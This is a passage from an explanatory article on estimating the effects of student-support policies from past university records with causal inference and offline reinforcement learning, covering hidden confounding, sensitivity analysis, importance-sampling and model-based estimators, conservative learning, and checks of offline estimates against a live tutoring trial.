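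$$A_t \perp Y(a_1,\dots,a_T) \mid H_t \quad \text{for every term } t$$

Here $A_t$ is the action in term $t$, $H_t$ is the student's recorded history up to that decision, $Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)$ is the outcome the student would have under a given sequence of actions, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The condition requires that, among students with the same recorded history, those who get coaching this term do not differ systematically from the others in how they would fare. Namkoong and colleagues write that this condition is "almost always violated" when the logging policy is unknown.

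Support can be missing because of an eligibility rule. If only students below an income limit could get a grant, the records contain no evidence about how grants affect students above it. The need for support can also conflict with the need to record hidden causes. If the advisors had coached all 200 students in crisis, recording the crisis would have meant it was no longer hidden, but the records would have had no uncoached students in crisis for comparison.

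A variable measured after the help may already include part of its effect. In *Actionable Insights from Observational Data*, Bajwa, Hunter and Das (2026) studied a school district that let any middle-school pupil choose advanced English. One of their models adjusts for each pupil's maths score at the end of the same year. This helps account for pupils who were doing well generally, but if advanced English also improves maths, the adjustment removes part of the benefit from the estimate. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret the result as the effect on English apart from any spillover into maths. Their machine-learning models allow more complicated relationships between variables, but still assume that the data include everything relevant to both enrolment and results.

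The same mistake is easy to make with retention. Suppose coaching in October raises retention by 10 points, 6 of them by improving that term's grades. Comparing students with equal December grades would show an effect of only about 4 points. The records that de Lima and Krohling used appear to pair each semester's aid with that semester's final grades, which the aid may already have changed.

When coaching is offered over several terms, December grades partly result from autumn coaching and also influence who gets coaching in spring. An analyst should adjust for them when estimating the effect of spring coaching but not when estimating the effect of autumn coaching. A method that works through the decisions one at a time can do this if the database keeps dated entries. If staff overwrite a field such as "owes fees" whenever it changes, nobody can reconstruct what an advisor knew in October.

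Some universities cannot check what helped, because they kept no record of the help they gave. In *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) used data on 32,593 Open University enrolments that had no such record. They modelled each student's weekly risk of withdrawing and simulated support by lowering that risk. The simulated students stayed longer, but the researchers point out that this follows from how they built the simulation and is not evidence that support works.

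### Checks and remedies

The easiest check is to interview advisors before training a policy. Advisors can explain why they offer each kind of help, and the analyst can mark which of those reasons the database contains. Interviews can also show which decisions depend most on unrecorded reasons. Namkoong and colleagues learned from an emergency physician that unrecorded conditions often influence the first decision about antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

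If a reason is missing, staff can start recording it, but a partial record may not be enough. Suppose the advisors had recorded the crisis for a random half of the 200 students. Adjusting for that record would change the estimated effect from -11.3 points to -4.2, which still has the wrong sign. Staff would also have to record crises among students who receive no coaching. Notes from coaching meetings don't cover those students, and at Georgia State advisors wrote comments on only about a third of their meetings. Recording more about students' private lives also reduces their privacy.

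A negative control is an outcome that the help could not have changed but that the hidden factor might have. In the coaching example, it might be requests for extra time on coursework in the month before coaching began. If half the students in crisis made such a request and 10% of the others did, the rate would be 34% among students who later got coaching and 13% among the rest. Coaching hadn't started, so it can't have caused this difference, and the two groups must already have differed.

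A study can pass a negative-control test and still be confounded, because the hidden factor may not affect the outcome that the analyst chose. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that with enough data such tests will reject a study even when its confounding is negligible, so a failed test does not show that the confounding is serious.

Eligibility cut-offs can provide a fairer comparison. If a university requires a study plan for students with a grade average below 2.0, those at 1.99 and 2.01 are probably much alike. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) applies this idea to Dutch pupils moving to secondary school. Teachers reconsidered their advice for pupils whose test scores reached a cut-off, and could upgrade it to a higher track. After adjusting for differences between schools, the study treats pupils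 exactly at the cut-off and those one point below it as if they had been assigned to the two groups at random.

The comparison fails if students can manipulate which side of the cut-off they fall on, or if something else, such as scholarship eligibility, changes at the same point. It also applies only to students near the cut-off, so there are few to compare. Even with a whole state's pupils, the Wisconsin cut-off study described earlier could not show whether the high-risk label had any effect.

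Some colleges already assign advisors at random, which provides another source of evidence. Suppose one advisor coaches 40% of students and another coaches 10%. With random assignment, both will have about the same share of students in crisis. If coaching raises retention by 10 points, 76% of the first advisor's students would stay and 73% of the second's. Dividing the 3-point difference in retention by the 30-point difference in coaching recovers the 10-point effect. But the estimate is imprecise, because with 500 students per advisor, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points either way.

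This calculation also assumes that the two advisors differ only in how often they coach, and there is reason to doubt that. Canaan, Deeb and Mouganie (2022) studied a college that randomly assigned first-year students to faculty advisors and found that better advisors substantially improved first-year grades and four-year graduation. If the advisor who coaches more is also better in other ways, the calculation attributes the whole benefit to coaching. Karas (2026), in *The Effect of Student–Advisor Match on Retention and Performance*, used random assignment at a small Dutch college and found that students benefited from an advisor in their own academic department, which is another way advisors can affect students apart from coaching. Random assignment is therefore better evidence about an advisor's overall effect than about the effect of any one thing the advisor does.

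If a rule or program allocates help, the university should log the inputs and the probability of each possible action when it makes each decision. Analysts then know the logging policy and don't have to estimate it. Analysts lose this advantage if staff can override the allocation for unrecorded reasons, so the log should include both the original allocation and what the student was finally offered. Namkoong and colleagues warn that even automated systems may use inputs that nobody saved.

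A university can deal with hidden causes directly by deliberately randomising who gets support. If the university in the example had drawn lots for its 250 coaching places, about 50 would have gone to students in crisis and 200 to others. On average, 82% of the coached students and 72% of the rest would have stayed. The 95% confidence interval around the 10-point difference would run from about 4 to 16 points. A university that doesn't want to leave students in crisis to chance could draw lots for only 100 places and let advisors fill the other 150. It would then learn the effect of coaching only for the students its advisors had not picked.

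### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

If none of these remedies is available, an analyst can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how far hidden factors might change the result. The analyst assumes that such factors exist, sets a limit on their strength, and works out every treatment effect consistent with the records.

The marginal sensitivity model, a widely used version, sets the limit with a number called Λ (lambda). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model assumes that knowing the hidden factor could multiply or divide a student's odds of treatment by at most Λ:

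$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{P(A=1 \mid x,u)\,/\,P(A=0 \mid x,u)}{P(A=1 \mid x)\,/\,P(A=0 \mid x)} \le \Lambda$$

Here $A=1$ means the student got coaching, $x$ is the student's record and $u$ is the hidden factor. If Λ is 1, hidden factors have no influence. In the example, 250 of the 1,000 students got coaching, so the odds of coaching based on the record alone are 250 to 750, or 1/3. For students in crisis, the odds are 150 to 50, or 3. That is 9 times as high, so Λ must be at least 9 for the model's assumption to hold for these students.

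The calculation works by reweighting students. If the analyst knew who was in crisis, each coached student in crisis would count as a third of a student, because coaching was three times as common in that group as overall. Each coached student not in crisis would count as two. The weighted retention rate of coached students would be 82%, the correct figure for coaching everyone. The analyst doesn't know who was in crisis, but Λ limits the possible weights. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give the limits as

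$$p + \frac{1-p}{\Lambda} \;\le\; w \;\le\; p + \Lambda(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of students with that record who received the action. For coaching, $p$ is 0.25, so at Λ = 9 the weights can run from 1/3 to 7, as long as they average 1. Giving the students who stayed as much weight as possible produces the highest retention rate consistent with the records, and giving them as little as possible produces the lowest. Doing the same for uncoached students and taking the difference gives these ranges, before any allowance for sampling error:

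| Λ | Possible effect of coaching on retention |
|---|---|
| 1 | -11.3 points |
| 1.5 | -26 to 0 points |
| 2 | -39 to +7 points |
| 3 | -48 to +17 points |
| 9 | -60 to +29 points |

The apparent harm is certain only when Λ is below 1.5. When Λ is 9, the range includes the true effect of +10 points but is too wide to give any guidance. These records therefore cannot show whether coaching helps or harms.

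The result depends on Λ, which the records do not determine. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves policymakers to choose it based on how much hidden selection they believe there is. To guide the choice, Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest leaving out one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. For example, if smoking is the strongest recorded influence on a medical treatment and leaving it out changes the odds by a factor of 3, a doctor might argue that no hidden factor is stronger and set Λ to 3.

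That argument is weaker for advising. Advisors meet students partly to learn what the database lacks, so the hidden reasons for an intervention may well be stronger than the recorded ones. If dropping any one recorded variable in the coaching example changed the odds by at most a factor of 3, the analyst would choose 3 when the true figure was 9. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that, in general, the true strength of confounding can differ from such a benchmark by any amount.

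They propose using a randomised trial to find a minimum for Λ. If the trial's result lies outside the range calculated from the records, the assumed Λ was too small. In the coaching example, a trial that found an effect of +10 points would rule out a Λ of 2, because the range for that value stops at +7. The range first includes +10 at a Λ of about 2.3, so the minimum would be about 2.3, or lower after allowing for sampling error. The method would correctly detect confounding, but this minimum is far below 9. The method also assumes that help has the same average effect on similar students inside and outside the trial.

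Readers of such an analysis should check which measure of strength it uses, because the same confounding can have different values on different measures. Namkoong and colleagues use a related measure, Γ (gamma), which compares the two hidden groups with each other instead of comparing each with the record. In the example, the odds of coaching are 3 for students in crisis and 1/7 for the others, so Γ is their ratio, 21.

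The Λ model's bound must hold for every student, so a few extreme cases can require a larger Λ for everyone. The model also fails if advisors coach every student in crisis, because the odds of coaching for that group are then infinite. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) extends the model to cover such cases. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) applies neural networks to several sensitivity models, but the analyst must still choose how much hidden confounding to assume.

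University staff may find it easier to judge a hidden group than an odds ratio. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) models hidden groups explicitly for this reason. An analyst could ask advisors questions they can discuss from experience: whether a fifth of these students might have been in a crisis, whether three-quarters of that fifth got coaching, and what share of them would have stayed without it. If 57.5% of the students in crisis and 78.75% of everyone else would have stayed without coaching, coaching had no effect. If the figures are 40% and 80%, coaching raised retention by 10 percentage points.

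### When hidden factors affect every term

Weak confounding can accumulate over a whole degree. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a simple model, adapted here to students. Half of the students will graduate and half will not, whatever the university does. Each term, advisors coach 59% of the future graduates and 41% of the others, which corresponds to a Γ of only 2, compared with 21 in the earlier example.

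After one term, 59% of coached students are future graduates, compared with 41% of uncoached students. After eight terms, the graduation rate is 94% among students coached every term and 6% among those never coached. An offline estimate would include the whole difference as an effect of coaching, although coaching had no effect on anyone. The odds of graduating among always-coached students are $\Gamma^{T/2}$ after $T$ terms, so they grow exponentially with $T$ and the estimated graduation rate approaches 100%.

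*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists education among the fields that rely on observational data. It calculates bounds on a policy's value because confounded records cannot yield a single figure. Useful bounds over several decisions require a further assumption about the hidden factors.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their sepsis simulation, they could still conclude that early antibiotics were better at a Γ of up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 under a cruder bound. When hidden factors can affect every decision, the bounds stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The one-decision assumption might suit a scholarship that a committee awards once, at entry, but it doesn't suit advising, because the Georgia State advisors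 met each student about ten times on average and could learn something new every time.

Another approach allows hidden factors in every term but assumes that they don't last from one term to the next. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) treats them as new random draws each period. Bruns-Smith and Zhou let them depend on the student's current recorded state, but not otherwise on the past. A brief illness might fit that assumption, but poverty usually would not. Bruns-Smith and Zhou name socioeconomic status as a factor that medical records are unlikely to capture well enough.

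An analyst can test their assumption. If nothing hidden carries over, adding last term's record should not improve a prediction of next term's state from this term's state and action. If it does, the analyst can add the earlier term to the state and test again. But each addition reduces support, because it spreads the same data over more possible histories. With ten actions, as at Espírito Santo, and 20 possible states, one extra term multiplies the number of possible histories by 200. Finding no improvement does not prove the assumption, since the dataset may be too small to reveal one.

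If the main worry is a lasting hidden factor and the test confirms that the past still matters, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own bounds. They recommend collecting better measurements or using a model that explicitly represents the hidden state. For a university whose students leave over money or family trouble, better measurement would mean recording hardship every term for all students, whether or not they receive help.

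## Estimating a policy's results from past records

A university that recorded hardship for every student, or assigned some of its help by lottery, may have removed most of the confounding from its records. It still can't judge a candidate policy directly from those records, because advisors were following a different policy at the time. Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened if the university had followed the candidate policy instead.

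Analysts can estimate a candidate policy's results from past records in two basic ways. They can give extra weight to students whose help happened to match the policy's choices, or they can model how students progress and predict their results under the policy. Other methods combine the two. All of these methods assume that no hidden factor influenced both the help students received and their outcomes.

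### Reweighting the students who match

Suppose a candidate policy would coach every first-year student with low grades, and the university coached a quarter of them. Importance sampling counts each coached student four times, so that each also stands in for three similar students who got no coaching. Over several terms it multiplies the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

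Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the candidate policy takes action $a$ for a student in state $s$, $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the same probability under the logging policy, $T$ is the number of terms, and $G_i$ is the discounted reward that student $i$ earned. If the candidate always makes the same choice in a given state, a student's weight is zero when the recorded action differs from the candidate's choice in any term. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that the method then discards that student's entire history.

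Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the estimate is correct on average if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Any single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the logging policy chose the candidate's action half the time in each of eight terms. A student's record would then have a 1 in 256 chance of matching the candidate's actions in all eight. Of 1,342 students, the number at Espírito Santo, only about 5 would match, and each would have a weight of 256.

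Ignoring discounting, the estimated graduation rate would be 3 × 256 / 1,342, or 57%, if three of those five students graduated, and 76% if four did. If six students matched and all graduated, the estimate would be 114%, an impossible rate.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of students:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

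The estimate is now an average of real students' outcomes, so it cannot exceed 100%. With three graduates among five matching students, it is 60%. The change introduces a small bias that shrinks as the data grow. The number of matching students stays the same, and if only one student matched, the estimate would be either 0% or 100%.

Both versions need the logging policy's probabilities. If nobody recorded them, an analyst has to estimate them, and the errors multiply across terms just as the weights do. Estimating 45% instead of 50% in each of eight terms would raise a matching student's weight from 256 to 595. The weighted version cancels an error only if it is the same for all students.

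The logging policy's probabilities can also change over time. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) found this in records from Pix, a digital skills platform that gave students harder questions as they progressed. A direct estimate of the value of the rule used in the last round was 1.98 on the study's reward scale. Estimates that pooled all rounds were 1.78 with ordinary importance sampling and 2.17 with weighted importance sampling. A university that changed its aid rules during the period it studies should estimate a separate logging policy for each set of rules.

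### Predicting results with a model

Importance sampling uses only 5 of the 1,342 students in the eight-term example, but the records cover 10,736 student-terms, and in about half of them the student received the action the candidate policy would have chosen. A model can estimate the effect of coaching in the third term from one student's records and in the fourth term from another's, then combine the estimates.

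Fitted Q-evaluation does this with a procedure close to Q-learning. It starts with an arbitrary estimate of the value of each action in each state, then repeatedly fits a new one:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\left[\,f(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))\,\right]^2$$

For each logged semester, fitted Q-evaluation adds the reward to the discounted value of the action the candidate policy would choose next. It then finds the function $f$ that best predicts these totals, and repeats both steps. Q-learning would use the best next action instead of the candidate's. In the earlier Q-learning example, the best next action was worth 0.80, which gave a total of 0.792. If the candidate would choose an action worth 0.70, the total in fitted Q-evaluation would be 0.693. The final estimate is the average value of the candidate's first choice among students entering the university.

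The method needs a state that captures everything in a student's past that affects the future. Otherwise it can join one student's early terms to the later terms of another whose situation was different, such as a student whose grades look fine but whose savings have run out. It also needs support in every state the candidate policy would lead students to, including states that were rare under the logging policy.

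Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 proof that the estimates can grow without limit even when the data are infinite and the model can represent the right answer. This can happen because each round has its own target, and the model must be able to represent all of those targets too. A more flexible model can make this worse. A table with one value for each action in each group of students, like the groups at Espírito Santo, does not have this problem, but it is accurate only if students in the same group have the same prospects.

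An analyst cannot easily check the model because nobody has observed students' results under the candidate policy, whereas an ordinary dropout predictor can be tested on students whose outcomes are known. Jiang and Xie warn that researchers who use fitted Q-evaluation to tune a policy's settings have no comparable way to tune the settings of fitted Q-evaluation itself.

A poor model can reverse the conclusion about whether a new policy is better than past practice. Girard and colleagues evaluated a policy for choosing the difficulty of exercises on ASSISTments, a tutoring platform. In the 2009 data, past practice earned a reward of about 0.64. A model-based estimate for the new policy was 0.79, 23% better, while weighted importance sampling gave 0.54, 16% worse. The model seems to have predicted gains from harder exercises that the students' answers did not support. In the 2015 data, the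 model's predictions were much closer to students' answers, and the two estimates for the same kind of policy were 1.17 and 1.08, both well above the 0.88 for past practice.

### Correcting the model with real outcomes

Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. For a single decision the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\hat V(s_i) + w_i\left(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

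where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the result the model predicts for student $i$ under the candidate and $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ is its prediction for the help the student actually received. The difference between $r_i$ and $\hat Q$ is the model's error for that student. Suppose the candidate would give every student a grant, and the model predicts that 70% would then graduate. If 62% of past grant recipients graduated, after weighting, the correction subtracts 8 points and the estimate becomes 62%. Over several terms, the method makes a correction in each term, using the weights accumulated so far.

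With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the logging probabilities are right, but this guarantee fails if both are wrong. If the model is poor, the estimate depends mostly on the correction, so it becomes as unstable as the weights.

MAGIC, one of the two estimators that de Lima and Krohling used, is meant to limit this instability by relying more on the model when the weighted estimate is noisy. It blends the two estimates to minimize the estimated error from both variance and bias. Since the true bias is unknown, MAGIC estimates it by how far the model's estimate falls outside a confidence interval around the doubly robust estimate. When a few students have most of the weight, that interval can be wide enough to include the model's estimate, and MAGIC then sets the estimated bias to zero even if the model is biased.

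### How many students an estimate really uses

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted students that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends the standard formula as a check:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The result equals the number of students if all weights are equal, and 1 if one student has all the weight. For the ten students in this invented example, it falls between 1 and 10.

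| Student | Weight | Weight squared | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | No |
| D | 1 | 1 | No |
| E | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| F | 0.3 | 0.09 | No |
| G | 0.2 | 0.04 | No |
| H | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| I | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| J | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 10 | 31.38 | 5 of 10 |

The effective sample size is 10² / 31.38, or 3.2. Half of the students graduated under past practice. The graduates' weights add up to 7.5 out of 10, so weighted importance sampling estimates that 75% would graduate under the candidate policy. Student A accounts for 50 of those 75 percentage points, so the estimate would have been 25% if A had dropped out.

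Now suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of graduating for every student, whatever help the student receives. The model-based estimate is then 50%. The doubly robust estimate is 75%, because it adds the 25-point difference between the weighted outcomes and the model's prediction. A blend that relied mostly on the model would stay close to 50%. For the same ten students, the doubly robust estimate is therefore 1.5 times the graduation rate under past practice, while the model-based estimate is 1.0 times that rate.

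This may be why the two estimates from Espírito Santo were so far apart, but readers can't tell because De Lima and Krohling do not report an effective sample size.

The effective sample can become very small. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested treatment policies on the records of 500 patients with about ten decisions each, close to the number of semesters per student at Espírito Santo. The effective sample size for the main policy was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the weight. For a policy trained just to imitate clinicians, it was only 2.5, because small differences between that policy and the estimated logging policy multiplied over ten decisions.

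The estimated value of that imitation policy was -0.48 with a doubly robust method and +0.58 with fitted Q-evaluation, on a scale where -1 means death and +1 means survival. These values correspond to survival rates of about a quarter and about four-fifths. For another policy, the doubly robust estimate was 1.14, which is higher than the value of 1 that would result if every patient survived.

A large effective sample does not guarantee support. In a hypothetical example, 700 of 1,000 students are doing well and 300 are failing. Advisors contact half of the first group and all of the second. With or without contact, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second graduate, so the overall rate is 75%. An analyst then evaluates a policy of contacting nobody.

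The 350 students who had no contact were all doing well. Each gets a weight of 2, for an effective sample size of 350. Weighted importance sampling estimates a 90% graduation rate if nobody is contacted, 15 points higher than under current practice. This estimate leaves out failing students, because the records contain no information about what happens to them without contact. Ordinary importance sampling gives 63%, because it in effect counts all 300 failing students as dropouts.

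*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger in sepsis care. A policy of never treating critically ill patients could score well because doctors rarely withhold treatment from them, so the data contain few of the deaths the policy would cause.

An analyst can find such gaps by calculating how often the candidate policy would choose an action that few or no similar students received. In the example, the share is 30%. The analyst should also check which students are affected, because a low overall share could still include nearly everyone who is failing. Zhao points out that even millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

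### Choosing among candidate policies

Researchers usually train many policies, with different algorithms, rewards and settings, and keep the one with the best estimate. That estimate will tend to be too high. Suppose 20 policies would all produce a graduation rate of 50%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 59% on average, and about 63% if there are 100 policies. Policies trained on the same records tend to share some of their errors, which reduces the overestimate but does not remove it.

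Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies with little support in the records, because their estimates vary most. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) measured this on sepsis records by setting no minimum effective sample size when choosing policies. The policy with the highest test estimate scored 96.3, with an effective sample size of 1.3 and a lower confidence limit of 57.3. Another scored 87.6, with an effective sample size of 528 and a lower limit of 85.1. The study's main analysis required an effective sample size of at least 200.

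Significance tests may not be enough to screen out such policies. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found in simulations that testing alone did not keep false discoveries low for policies far from the logging policy. Also requiring a minimum effective sample size helped.

A team can avoid inflated estimates by evaluating the chosen policy on students who played no part in training or selection. Their outcomes contain new random variation, so the luck that helped the policy get selected does not affect the new estimate. In the example with 20 equal policies, the selected policy's estimate on new students would average 50%. The test works only once, because a team that adjusts the policy after a disappointing result and tests again on the same students is selecting on the test data.

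The test students should come from a later intake than the training students. A random split puts students from the same years, with the same advisors and aid rules, in both groups. Zhao warns that this can hide changes in how an institution works. A university planning to use a policy next year needs to know whether patterns from earlier years still hold.

The later intake in such a test must have had time to graduate. De Lima and Krohling's records covered students who both began and ended their studies between 2008 and 2018. A student who entered in 2016 would be included only if they graduated or left within about two years, and most students whose studies end that soon are dropouts. A test on the 2016 intake would therefore use an unrepresentative group. The analyst should instead choose an intake that began long enough ago for its students to have graduated, and include all of them.

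Setting students aside for testing also leaves fewer for both learning and evaluating a policy. If a fifth of 1,342 students formed the test set, about one of them would match the candidate policy in all eight terms of the example. Repeated random splits can at least show how unstable the results are. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes splitting the data 50 times, each time learning a new policy on four-fifths of the data and evaluating it on the rest. This measures variation within the same period, so it can't replace testing on a later intake.

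### Staying close to past practice

Conservative learning tries to prevent the problem earlier by making the algorithm less likely to choose actions with little evidence behind them. The simplest version ranks actions by the lower bound of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate. The figures below are again invented and describe one group of students. Each lower bound has 95% confidence.

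| Help | Students who received it | Graduated | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 60% | 57% |
| Grant | 400 | 66% | 62% |
| Grant and study plan | 3 | 100% | 37% |

An ordinary algorithm would choose the grant with the study plan because all three students who received both graduated. A conservative one would choose the grant alone. The bound for the combination is low because, even if the true graduation rate with both were 37%, three out of three students would graduate about one time in twenty.

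Jiang and Xie show that, if the bounds hold, the action this approach chooses can fall short of any alternative by no more than the gap between that alternative's true value and its lower bound. If the grant alone truly produces 66%, the algorithm's choice can be at most about 4 points worse. The guarantee is weak for the combination because its lower bound is so low. The algorithm may therefore miss help that works well but that few students have received.

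Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to sequences of decisions. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each logged semester:

$$\alpha\left[\,\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{logged}})\right]$$

The penalty grows when the algorithm assigns much higher values to other actions than to the one the student received. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. When $\alpha$ is zero, the method is ordinary Q-learning. When $\alpha$ is very high, the policy mostly repeats the most common past choices.

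During training, some algorithms compare each policy with current practice under every model of student progress that fits the data reasonably well. They choose the policy whose smallest gain across those models is largest. According to Jiang and Xie, this policy cannot be worse than current practice if one of those models is correct.

A policy that stays close to past practice in each decision may not stay close over a whole degree. Pei and colleagues had a model propose eight treatments that clinicians might plausibly choose, then selected the one with the highest estimated value. This can make a single treatment up to eight times as likely as it was under the proposing model, and a sequence of ten treatments up to about a billion times as likely. This was the policy with an effective sample size of 1.9.

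At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues imposed a stricter limit by mixing each policy with the clinicians' estimated choices until the weights were well spread. For policies built on a simple numerical model, the effective sample size was then at least 97 in test groups of about 190 patients. But choosing the best of eight treatments no longer gave a clear gain over the model's own proposals. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the limit may not be the reason. Still, a policy that can be evaluated well from past records has less room to improve on the decisions in them.

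Conservative penalties also cannot make up for information missing from the state. Crosse and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning at three penalty strengths to choose among five dropout predictors. The conservative versions imitated the correct choices more closely than ordinary Q-learning did, but they were no more accurate. Every method they trained was right about 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the best single predictor. Students who looked alike in the data often needed different predictors, and the methods could not distinguish these students at any penalty strength.

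### Lower bounds and the decision to deploy

A university can apply the same caution to its final decision by deploying a policy only if a lower bound on the policy's result exceeds the result of current practice. With a valid 95% bound, a policy that is no better than current practice has at most a 5% chance of being approved. This rule keeps current practice unless the evidence shows that the new policy is better, which is reasonable when the university already knows its present graduation rate.

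The rule is hard to satisfy over many terms. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, depends only on the number of students and the range of possible values. With 1,342 students and weights of up to 256, it subtracts 855 percentage points from the estimate, so no policy could pass. Bounds based on the actual variation in outcomes are tighter. The next table assumes a graduation rate of 50% under current practice and 60% under the candidate, and a logging policy that chose the candidate's action half the time. It uses weighted importance sampling and an approximate 95% bound.

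| Decisions in a row | Matching students out of 1,342 | Standard error | Students needed for a typical bound to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 671 | 1.9 points | 130 |
| 2 | 336 | 2.7 points | 260 |
| 4 | 84 | 5.3 points | 1,040 |
| 8 | 5 | 21 points | 16,600 |

A university with 1,342 records could confirm a 10-point improvement over four decisions, but not over eight. Models can reduce the number of students needed, but the estimate then depends on the model's accuracy.

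Evaluating a smaller change can also give a useful bound. The candidate policy could choose only the help in the first term, with current practice continuing afterwards. The weight then contains a single ratio, as in the first row of the table. Changing one term would probably help less, but about 1,500 students would be enough to detect a 3-point improvement. If the result is good, the university could consider changing the next decision too.

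The bound must account for all the main sources of uncertainty. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate it, draws many new samples of students from the records and recalculates the estimate for each. It fails when the estimate depends on only a few students. If all five matching students graduated, any resample that included at least one of them would also give 100%, so the interval would have no width. An exact calculation for five graduates out of five gives a lower bound of 55%.

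Intervals can also leave out errors in the model. Pei and colleagues resampled patients without refitting their models. Fitted Q-evaluation then gave the imitation policy a narrow 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.60, even though the doubly robust estimate was -0.48. At Espírito Santo, the 95% bands covered variation across three training runs per clustering method, but did not measure how much the results might change with a different set of students.

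Testing several policies makes it more likely that one will pass the rule by chance. If a university tests 20 policies that are no better than current practice, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To limit this risk, the university can choose a single policy before looking at the test data, or divide the 5% error rate by the number of policies it tests.

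Even a valid calculation gives the wrong answer if confounding remains. In the earlier coaching example with hidden crises, data on 10,000 students would give a lower bound of 76.5% retention for coaching nobody. That is higher than the 74.5% under the advisors, so a policy that lowers retention would pass the rule. The bound accounts only for the error from having a limited number of students, so it should come with a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes.

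Failing the rule means that the university's records can't settle whether a policy helps or harms students, not that the policy is harmful. With eight decisions and 1,342 students, most policies that would raise the graduation rate by 10 points would still fail.

### What to report with an offline estimate

Zhao proposes a standard record for medical studies that suits student retention equally well. Researchers would use at least two kinds of estimator where feasible and report any disagreement between them as a finding. The table adapts the parts on offline estimates and gives a warning sign for each.

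| Item | What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Several estimators | Weighted, model-based and doubly robust estimates for every policy | Some estimates are above current practice and others below |
| Intervals | Results from resampling whole students and refitting the models each time | The interval is much narrower than the gap between estimators |
| Effective sample size | The figure after each term, with the largest single weight | A few students carry most of the weight |
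| Unsupported actions | The share of the candidate's choices that few or no similar students received, with the cut-off used | The unsupported choices mostly concern struggling students |
| Simple baselines | The same estimates for current practice, no contact, the same help for everyone and a simple rule | No contact scores well, or the simple rule matches the candidate |
| Selection | The number of policies tried and the intake used for the final test | The team used the test intake more than once |

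## How well offline estimates have predicted live results

A university can check an offline estimate by using the policy and measuring what happens. No published trial appears to have tested a learned retention policy, so the evidence comes from tutoring software, where a policy chooses hints or exercises.

### A close match in science practice

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* has the most detailed comparison of offline estimates with live results. CK-12, an American non-profit, runs a website where school pupils practise science questions. After a wrong answer, the software shows one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and the pupil tries again. From August 2022 to January 2023, the software chose this help at random in the biology course. The researchers used the records to learn a policy that chose the best help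 for each of 1,336 questions, and they estimated its results on practice sessions kept out of training. In April 2023 they randomly assigned new biology sessions to the learned policy or to random help.

| Outcome in biology | Offline: random help | Offline: learned policy | Predicted gain | Live: random help | Live: learned policy | Live gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt is correct | 55.1% | 66.4% | 11.3 points | 58.5% | 68.3% | 9.8 points |
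| Pupil reaches ten correct answers in the session | 82.0% | 82.7% | 0.7 points | 67.6% | 71.2% | 3.6 points |

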